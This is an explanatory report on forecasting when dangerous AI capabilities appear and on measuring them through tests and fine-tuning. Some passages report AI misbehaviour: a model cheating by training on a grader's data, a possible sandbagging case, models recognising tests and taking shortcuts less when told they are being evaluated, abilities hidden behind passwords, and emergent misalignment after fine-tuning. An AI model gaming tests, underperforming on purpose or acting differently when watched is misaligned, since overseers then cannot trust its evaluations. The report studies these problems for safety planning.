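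In this formula, z is the base-ten logarithm of compute, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the remaining letters are constants. At 10^24 operations, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A high curve suits risk planning better than an average because a malicious user can pick the best model available.

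To test whether the curves held over time, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and measured the share of models from the next period that fell below them. On four benchmarks, that share stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, newer models beat the curve more often than expected. This is discouraging because planners most need the curve for skills that are improving quickly.

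The researchers also compared the periods only at levels of compute that both covered, so their check doesn't show how well the curves predict a larger model's performance. Accounting for compute improved the predictions less than one might expect. A baseline that ignored it had an average calibration error of 3.6%, against 2.2% for the curve. The researchers add that a new kind of training could raise the attainable score at the same compute. They would notice this when newer models started to exceed the curve, but by then the capability would already exist.

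### Signs of ability in models that still fail

When every model fails a test, some may still be closer to passing than others. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a way to measure this. The researchers run a model over an expert's written solution and compare its prediction at each token with what the expert wrote. They record, for example, whether the expert's token was among the model's five likeliest, and how confident the model was when its first choice was wrong. Ten such measures, each averaged in eight ways, make 80 proxy metrics. The idea is that a model unable to find the solution by itself may still give the crucial steps a high probability once it has seen the earlier ones.

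The researchers used results on four benchmarks to learn how to combine the metrics, then used the combination to predict how 18 models would rank on two others. Over all such splits, the average correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Ranking the same models by their loss on web text gave only 0.36.

Ranking existing models doesn't show when a capability will appear, so another of their experiments is more relevant here. They forecast a model's later accuracy from early checkpoints in its training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing alternatives. To use this method for a dangerous capability, a company would need expert solutions to the dangerous task. Worked answers to olympiad problems are easy to find, but a correct account of how to make a pathogen is itself hazardous, and the company would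 have to commission it and then protect it.

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning instead. A model that fails a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt may succeed once researchers have fine-tuned it on that task. The more examples they use, the weaker the model that can begin to succeed. They described the relationship between score and loss with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

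L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then fitted an equation for how E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a stronger model should start to do the task without fine-tuning.

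They tested this on four benchmarks that larger models could already do, so they knew the results they were trying to predict. They fitted the equations to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the predictions against the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the stronger checkpoints from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it could predict the results of models with up to 4.3 and 3.9 times as much compute. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the limits were only 1.9 and 2.3 times.

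Developers could address the objection that companies keep changing their training data by refitting the forecast after each change, though this would take extra work. A second OpenLLaMA family, which differed from the first only in its data, began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss, and the method predicted this from the small models alone.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check, because they had no model large enough. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of the problems. Their method predicted that real success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Going from 70 to 325 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 0.15, so their standard for a successful prediction, an error under 0.1, seems rather loose for large models. An error of that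 size could mean that the model needed is twice as large as expected.

The method needs a named task and usually a few hundred training examples for it. Snell and colleagues also doubt that it would work as well on tasks that combine many skills, such as the long jobs AI agents carry out. Many of the tasks that worry developers are like this.

### An alarm inside the network

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction, a simple form of copying, would appear in a particular training run. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, a model with this skill predicts B. Earlier research had shown that before induction appears, one of the network's attention heads usually learns to look back at the previous token. Howe used that head as the precursor and set an alarm to go off when it reached a fixed strength.

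Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an artificial language, changing only the random seed between runs. The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the model learned the skill, or about 15% of training, with a range of 825 to 1,125 steps. Models with earlier alarms also learned the skill earlier (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but came a median of only 50 steps ahead, so it detected the change as it happened.

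All the runs learned the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a fixed guess in the middle would have been off by at most about 900 steps. The alarm was more precise. Howe used half the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the step at which the skill appeared in all 15 of the others. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it under new conditions, and it was right in ten out of ten runs with a wider network and nine out of ten with a different language.

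False alarms also matter, because a company that repeatedly stops work for nothing will start to ignore the alarm. Howe therefore trained networks that could not learn induction. Some were trained on text without repetition, and others had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

Howe then designed a language in which looking back one token was useful for another reason. This precursor therefore appeared whether or not the network could ever learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where it could not. Howe fixed this by requiring a second sign at the same time, a slight improvement in copying. The combined alarm gave no false alarms and a median of 1,900 steps' notice. It came from understanding how the skill works, and someone who knew only that the first alarm had been perfect so far would have had no reason to look for it.

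The fixed notice of 975 steps also turned out to depend on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, the interval between the alarm and the skill became 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the skill's appearance. Multiplying the alarm's step number by 1.19 gave a better forecast, and a range based on this rule was right in all five runs at a new learning rate.

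This is careful work on a very small scale, run on one consumer graphics card, and Howe lists the obstacles to using the method at the frontier. Most dangerous capabilities lack a known precursor like the one induction has. Howe could also train many copies, including ones that could not learn the skill, while a frontier developer usually has a single run. The results support forecasting for named skills with known precursors in small models, and reading the paper's title more broadly would be a mistake.

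### From compute to weeks

Suppose the chatbot company multiplies its training compute by five every year and trains each model for 90 days. The table converts the best results above into time, on the generous assumption that they hold for a dangerous capability. For the two methods that work within a training run, the capability is assumed to appear on the last day.

| Method | What the company needs first | Furthest successful forecast | Notice |
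|---|---|---|---|
| Extending scores that are above chance | Models that can partly do the task | 1,000 times the compute | About 4 years |
| Fine-tuning weaker models | Training examples for the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | 5 to 11 months |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions | 18 times the compute, within a run | 85 days |
| Internal precursor | A known precursor | The last 16% or so of the way to the skill | 14 days |

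The method with the longest notice works only after models have begun to succeed at a task. If the task is harmful, that may already be too late, because an attacker who can try many times does not need a high success rate. Using the proxy metrics, the company would have one day more than its twelve weeks if it made the forecast on day five and acted at once. Fourteen days is too short for the planned work but long enough to decide to keep the model on the company's own servers.

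The times in the first two rows also depend on the company's compute growing fivefold a year. If it grew 25-fold a year, those times would be halved, so a forecast that was right about the model could still be wrong about the date.

### The break in 2026

The pace of AI progress can change quickly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers compare their progress by perplexity, a version of pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

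According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. A company that had planned to spend the first year hiring would still be hiring when models reached 0.70.

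A forecaster who fitted a line to the years 2022 to 2025 could not have anticipated this from the line's error bars. Researchers usually calculate error bars from how widely past results scatter around the trend, which assumes that the process behind the trend continues. When a company changes how it trains models, the slope is wrong and the error grows each month. Fitting a new line only partly solves the problem, because the new slope is based on less than a year of models. METR now estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

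Observers disagree about what the break means. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once, with spare computing power to use up. If so, the fast rate may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little unseen data. The backlog explanation seems plausible to some observers, partly because it fits public information, but it would not have helped a planner who relied on the old trend, because a one-off burst can use up the preparation time as thoroughly as a permanent change.

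Breaks in a trend are also hard to recognise when they begin. When Anthropic's Mythos model looked ahead of trend on programming tasks, Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this might be a fluke, since one data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend. His statistical reasoning is sound, but a developer that waits for several more models before revising its dates loses time it may need.

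A forecast stated in terms of loss is less sensitive to changes in the speed of progress. If Snell and colleagues were right about the loss at which models begin to solve APPS problems, that figure would stay right however soon a company reached it. But it would fail if models became able to do more at the same loss, and they have. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

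Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast the relationship between loss and capability changes. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. If it roughly does, a table matching losses to dangerous capabilities would need regular revision even if it were correct when written.

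The two kinds of progress have also broken from their trends at different times. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best score on it began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In 2026 the loss broke from its trend, and Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching break. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, which loss does not measure. A company that followed only one of these measures would have missed one of the breaks.

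### What human forecasters expected

People can account for a new training method or a change in investment before it shows up in a fitted curve, but the dates they predict may still be unreliable.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median expert put the annual risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical capabilities, including the ability to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

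Most participants did not expect AI to surpass human performance on the virology test until after 2030, but test results had already shown it doing so. They were considering the right capability but were years late on the date, so a company that scheduled its safeguards by their forecast would have started after the capability had arrived.

The study's conditional estimates are more useful because they don't depend on predicting when a capability will arrive. Once a company learns that models have passed the virology test, it can use the higher risk estimate. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that experts expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if developers kept model weights private and guarded against attempts to get round refusals, and if companies that make synthetic DNA screened customers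 and orders. However, there is little past data for checking an estimate of 0.3% a year, so the direction of these estimates deserves more trust than their size.

A planner who still needs a date could assume that experts tend to predict capabilities too late, and move their dates earlier. But it is hard to know how much earlier, because one large error about a virology test is weak evidence of how wrong experts are about hacking, or even about other laboratory work.

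### Capabilities that nobody has named

Every method so far starts from a task somebody has chosen. Extrapolation needs scores on the task, fine-tuning needs examples of it, proxy metrics need expert solutions to it, Howe's alarm needs a precursor to it, and human forecasters need a question to answer.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to predict how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on tests from published papers, using only written descriptions of the tests with the names and results removed. On papers from 2025, its average error was 14.8 points out of 100, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. Seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points on a smaller set, only slightly better than the 21.7 from guessing the average.

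An error of nearly 15 points is too large for setting a deadline, and the predictions were about models that already existed. The method is still useful because it needs few resources. A company could describe hundreds of possible dangerous capabilities, rank them by how likely a model seems to have them, and build proper tests for the most likely ones. That would leave fewer capabilities unlisted, but it would still miss any that nobody thought to describe.

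General measures of progress can be used without a list of specific capabilities to look for, but they don't show which capabilities will appear. OpenAI expected transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which indicates roughly when they might arrive but not what a safeguard should stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

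Howe also tested a more general internal signal that did not use the task's correct answers. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice in a small image-recognition network. But in a confirmation test Howe had specified beforehand, the signal appeared in networks that never gained the ability, and it was largely a response to changes Howe had made to the training. A sudden fall in loss or a strange internal signal can still be a good reason to test a model sooner and more widely, but the developer has to decide what to test for.

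## Can tests show what a model can do, and does the answer last after fine-tuning?

After deciding what to test for, a developer still has to measure it accurately. The chatbot company's table of safeguards had no row for its model's biology knowledge. A frontier safety framework in effect adds that row to the current profile, because the target depends on it. The entry can be wrong from the start if testers miss something the model can do, and even a correct entry can go out of date when someone changes the model.

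### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do it, but a model that fails may also be capable of it, because weak elicitation can hide a capability. A test result, m, is therefore normally a lower bound on the capability, c.

The tools that testers provide can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a test in which models make a small program run faster on a chip. Anthropic counts a 200-fold speed-up as equal to eight hours of work and a 300-fold one as equal to forty. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, managed 190-fold with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and so fell just short of the eight-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold, the same model managed 427-fold, well past the forty-hour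 mark.

Tests can also understate a model's abilities when testers run out of time or computing power. Outside testers asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Anthropic calls the result a lower bound because the experiments were slow and the testers could run only a limited number. Simple mistakes can also make a model look less capable. During its own tests, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text when some could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and its conclusions did not change, but a similar bug could hide an ability in another model.

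Models may also do badly because they refuse. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to turn down harmful requests.

Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough, and it could also release abilities locked with a different password. But because someone has to supply the demonstrations, the method may be unreliable for skills at which the model is better than any human demonstrator, which is where a developer would most want to use it.

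Scores can also be too high. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in its tests of AI research skills. On a forecasting task, for example, it found the data the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic threw out the affected runs and had people check the top scores. Without checks like these, m could be higher than c and would no longer be a lower bound.

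### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Quick tests can rule out a dangerous capability more easily than they can confirm one, and a worked example shows how much the result depends on the test's difficulty.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. It gives the model a quiz on the necessary knowledge, and a dangerous model would pass this quiz 98% of the time. How much the developer learns from the result depends on how often harmless models also pass. The figures below are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones.

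| Quiz | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for current models | 30% | 0.7% | 45% |
| Easy for current models | 95% | 9% | 20.5% |

Failing the hard quiz is strong evidence that the model is harmless, but passing it doesn't settle whether it is. The easy quiz is saturated, meaning almost every model passes it, so a pass raises the developer's estimate only from 20% to 20.5%.

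How much a fail on the hard quiz should reassure us also depends on how well the testers elicit what the model knows. If they bring out a dangerous model's knowledge only 70% of the time, a model that fails has an almost 10% chance of being dangerous, instead of 0.7%.

To confirm that a model has a dangerous capability, testers need a task so close to the real one that few harmless models would pass. Such tasks are slow and expensive, and Karnofsky pointed out that the most convincing one is an experiment nobody can run.

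### The ambiguous zone in biology

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests. Anthropic wrote that it could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but that passing the tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic had also supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

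If a slow trial finds that a model gave dangerous help, the result is still useful after a stronger model appears, because the stronger model probably can too. But the developer learns little about the stronger model from a finding that the older one was harmless.

For each test in the Mythos Preview system card, published in April, Anthropic set in advance the level it would consider notable.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos Preview |
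|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Experts' rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | 2 |
| Fatal errors in a laboratory protocol, out of 18 | Below 1.8 | 4.3 |

The model reached the notable level on all three automated tests, though its predecessor had already reached it on two of them. More than a dozen experts rated the model. The median expert thought it saved meaningful time, two biologists compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it the top mark. Several noticed that the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One of them suggested this was because people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field.

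The protocol trial came closest to a real task. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders counted the errors that would have ruined it. The twelve who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The comparison is rough because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in the work instead of three, but it suggests that differences of about one error mean little in groups this small. The trials took longer than the automated tests, so they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

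Anthropic found it hard to tell with confidence whether the model had passed the threshold for help with known weapons, and applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It believed the model had not passed the higher threshold for help with new weapons. When tests cannot rule out that a model has passed a threshold, a developer running gap analysis can sensibly plan as if it has. The developer then records "not ruled out" in the current profile and uses the target for models past the threshold. This may lead the developer to add safeguards that it does not need, and it works only if the stronger safeguards already exist or the developer can hold the model back until they do.

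### Relying on judgement

The same system card describes a similar problem with the automation of AI research. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule out this capability in earlier models, reasoning that any model that failed them lacked skills needed to automate research. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human thresholds on all of the tasks, so Anthropic stopped treating them as evidence that the model was below the capability threshold.

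Anthropic relied instead on trends in capability, which it describes as noisy and backward-looking, and on the experience of its own staff. In a survey of 18 of them, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so. It decided that the model was below the threshold mainly because of a qualitative judgement by the officer responsible for the policy, based on conversations with employees and on watching their work.

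That judgement may well have been right. People who work with a model every day notice failures that tests miss, and the system card gives several examples, including a tutorial in which the user kept finding errors after twice asking for a fact-check. But an outsider cannot repeat a judgement as they could rerun a test. Relying on judgement also makes the profile depend on people whose employer wants to use the model.

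### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently in the two. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. The models scored from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

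Asking models directly shows the most they can recognise if they answer honestly, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the models did. Direct questions do not show what a model notices when nobody asks, or whether it acts on what it notices.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models which mention being tested behave much as they would otherwise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a newer test, from November, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did behave differently. The model took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same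 line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 also suggest that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The system card, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked this awareness to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction.

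Most of this research is about how models behave, but a capability threshold concerns what they can do. The equivalent problem in capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests. Researchers read the twenty it flagged and classed one as possible sandbagging. In that case, the model had obtained the answers to a task and submitted a less accurate result than it could have, apparently to avoid looking as if it had cheated. Sandbagging therefore seems rare in these tests, although this check would miss any that left no trace in the transcript.

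If a model hid an ability, the profile would be wrong from the start, and repeating the same test would not correct it. Fine-tuning might bring out the ability, as it did for Greenblatt and Roger. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activations and made it behave in a test as it did with real users. Adjusting activations requires access to the weights, which outside testers of closed models usually lack.

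### What tools and later training can add

Even a good measurement describes the model on one day. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much people could improve a model afterwards. They reviewed published results on techniques such as giving a model a web browser, telling it to reason step by step, and picking the best of many answers. For each technique they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

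gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to perform as well. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question, though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer's extra training took roughly 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

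The chatbot company multiplies its compute by five every year. By this measure, a customer who spent very little on the right technique could raise one skill of this year's model to the level the company expected next year. However, the gains were mostly limited to particular kinds of task. Davidson and colleagues also took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The figures are old, and many of these techniques are now standard in commercial models, so they would probably add less today. But Opus 4.6's two scores show that better software can still more than double a result.

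A tool that appears after the company runs its tests makes an accurate profile out of date, but if the tool already existed and the testers left it out, the profile was wrong from the start. The company may have trouble telling which has happened. It can respond to an omission by adding the tool to its tests, but if new tools keep appearing, it has to keep testing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can try to improve a model before others do. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

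The researchers acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's training methods. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity, with suitable tools for each. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline of 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model of the time, on one test and lower on the others. On tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two scored about the same.

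In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. On simulated network attacks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either field.

The test accounts for changes after assessment by measuring what the model could become. A profile based on the strongest modification tested stays valid longer than one based only on the released version. How much longer depends on how closely OpenAI approached the real worst case. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their tools basic, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

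They also estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the hardest hacking puzzles. That might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but much less so for one who has to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Removing refusals revealed an ability the model already had, which is one reason researchers have argued about whether fine-tuning adds any abilities.

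### Does fine-tuning add an ability or uncover one?

The strongest opposing claim comes from *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which concludes that pretraining sets a limit on capability that later training cannot raise. Its evidence is a model that matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, after fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples. The paper argues that so little training could only have taught the model to express reasoning it had already learned. If this were true, planners could rely on a sufficiently thorough test at release, because its results would stay accurate whatever anyone did to the model later.

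There is some experimental evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model's occasional successes reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved these problems in an average of 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved each one at least once when given 64 attempts. However, when the researchers continued another training run for much longer, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, and they think some of the later gains may be genuine improvements in reasoning.

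*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reports much larger changes. On some tasks, the original model never succeeded, even with the maximum number of attempts allowed, but the fine-tuned model succeeded up to 67.2% of the time. It is hard to explain this as fine-tuning uncovering an ability the model already had, unless the original model could have succeeded with far more attempts than anyone would make.

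Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a new capability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a better score after training does not by itself show a new capability. That depends on what the model could practically produce before, within some limit on attempts and training. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) says the answer depends on the starting model, and proposes testing whether that model ever produces a full solution in a feasible number of attempts and whether it can perform the component skills one at a time. Training can make full solutions more frequent if they already turn up, but it may or may not succeed if the model has the component skills and can't combine them. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, mastering the components did not guarantee that reinforcement learning could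 teach a model to combine them.

This suggests two precautions for a developer, the second much more work than the first. The first is to sample more answers per question, because a profile based on one attempt is already wrong if the model would succeed within 64. The second is to fine-tune the model before somebody else does. If the model fails however many times it tries, the profile may be accurate until the model is fine-tuned, and the developer can learn in advance what would change only by doing the fine-tuning.

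The usual definition of a capability blurs this distinction because it includes what a model can do when competently trained. Read strictly, it counts a skill that a little fine-tuning would add as one the model already has. But with unlimited training one could teach a model almost anything, so the definition needs a limit on effort. OpenAI set one by imagining an attacker. A profile that lists a capability as absent should also state how many attempts the testers made, which tools they used and how much training they tried.

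### When fine-tuning changes behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change what a model tends to do without giving it any new ability. In the best-known case, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025, a small amount of training on a narrow task made a model misbehave on unrelated ones. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks to write code with security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some of the answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

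Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The name is confusing here because the effect has nothing to do with abilities that appear in larger models. GPT-4o could presumably have written flawed code and villainous speeches before the fine-tuning, so neither its capability, c, nor the target, T(c), rose. The safeguards, S, became weaker, since a model's inclination to behave well is itself a safeguard. The gap therefore opens because S falls, and the entry for safeguards goes out of date. A developer that retested only for dangerous knowledge would find no change.

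Ordinary behaviour tests can miss the problem too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations, as a developer might to dilute bad data. Even with 90% insecure code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also told it to format its answer as code, which made the prompt look like the training data, it did so 25% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22%. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not remove the effect either.

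In a smaller demonstration, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These experiments are artificial, and the methods researchers use against emergent misalignment did reduce it. But the experiments show that a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence about a model fine-tuned on unknown data.

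Misalignment after fine-tuning may be partly predictable beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning led to broad misalignment that varied between questions. A model's internal activations on a question, recorded before the fine-tuning, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A tester could use such predictions to choose questions for a retest.

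### Hosted models and released weights

The chatbot company has more options while it keeps the weights. It can run a customer's fine-tuning on its own machines and test the result before anyone uses it. Hosting doesn't prevent harmful changes, since Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. But the company holds the customer's training examples and can write test prompts that resemble them, which are the prompts most likely to reveal hidden misbehaviour. It can also retest the model when a better scaffold appears, add a filter, or withdraw the model altogether. The company can then correct an out-of-date profile, if it keeps testing and is willing to disappoint customers.

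A developer that has released a model's weights can still retest its own copy. It might discover that a new technique makes the model dangerous and update the profile, but it would have no way to close the gap because it doesn't control the copies other people have. Wallace and colleagues cite this lack of meaningful interventions after release as a reason to examine closely how much an open model adds to what attackers can already use. The assessment before release therefore has to cover everything people might do to the model for as long as they use it, including techniques that nobody has invented yet. A prudent developer would set a stricter target for released weights than for a hosted model with the same test results.

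In OpenAI's comparison, several rival open models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had not given those rivals the same worst-case training, so it probably underestimated them. That makes the release of gpt-oss look safer, because attackers would have had good alternatives without it. But Wallace and colleagues point out that if developers judge a release only by how much it adds to existing open models, a series of releases can each add very little and still reach a dangerous level together. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 80, the best open model scores 60, and the rule lets each new release beat the best open model by two points. Ten releases could then reach 80 without any developer breaking the rule.

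## What happened when real models exceeded their developers' plans?

Since 2025, developers have had to decide what to do with several models whose capabilities exceeded, or may have exceeded, what their plans allowed for. Four of these cases have enough public documentation to compare the plan with the outcome.

### Biological-weapons safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed help with biological weapons as a danger and linked a capability threshold for it to stronger safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In October 2024, while its models still ran under the level below, Anthropic described the safeguards it was building. Classifiers, models trained to spot dangerous content, would check questions and answers in real time. A slower system would examine suspicious conversations more thoroughly, and staff would respond quickly when someone bypassed the filters.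 Employees would need approval for access to the model weights, and that access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to catch thieves.

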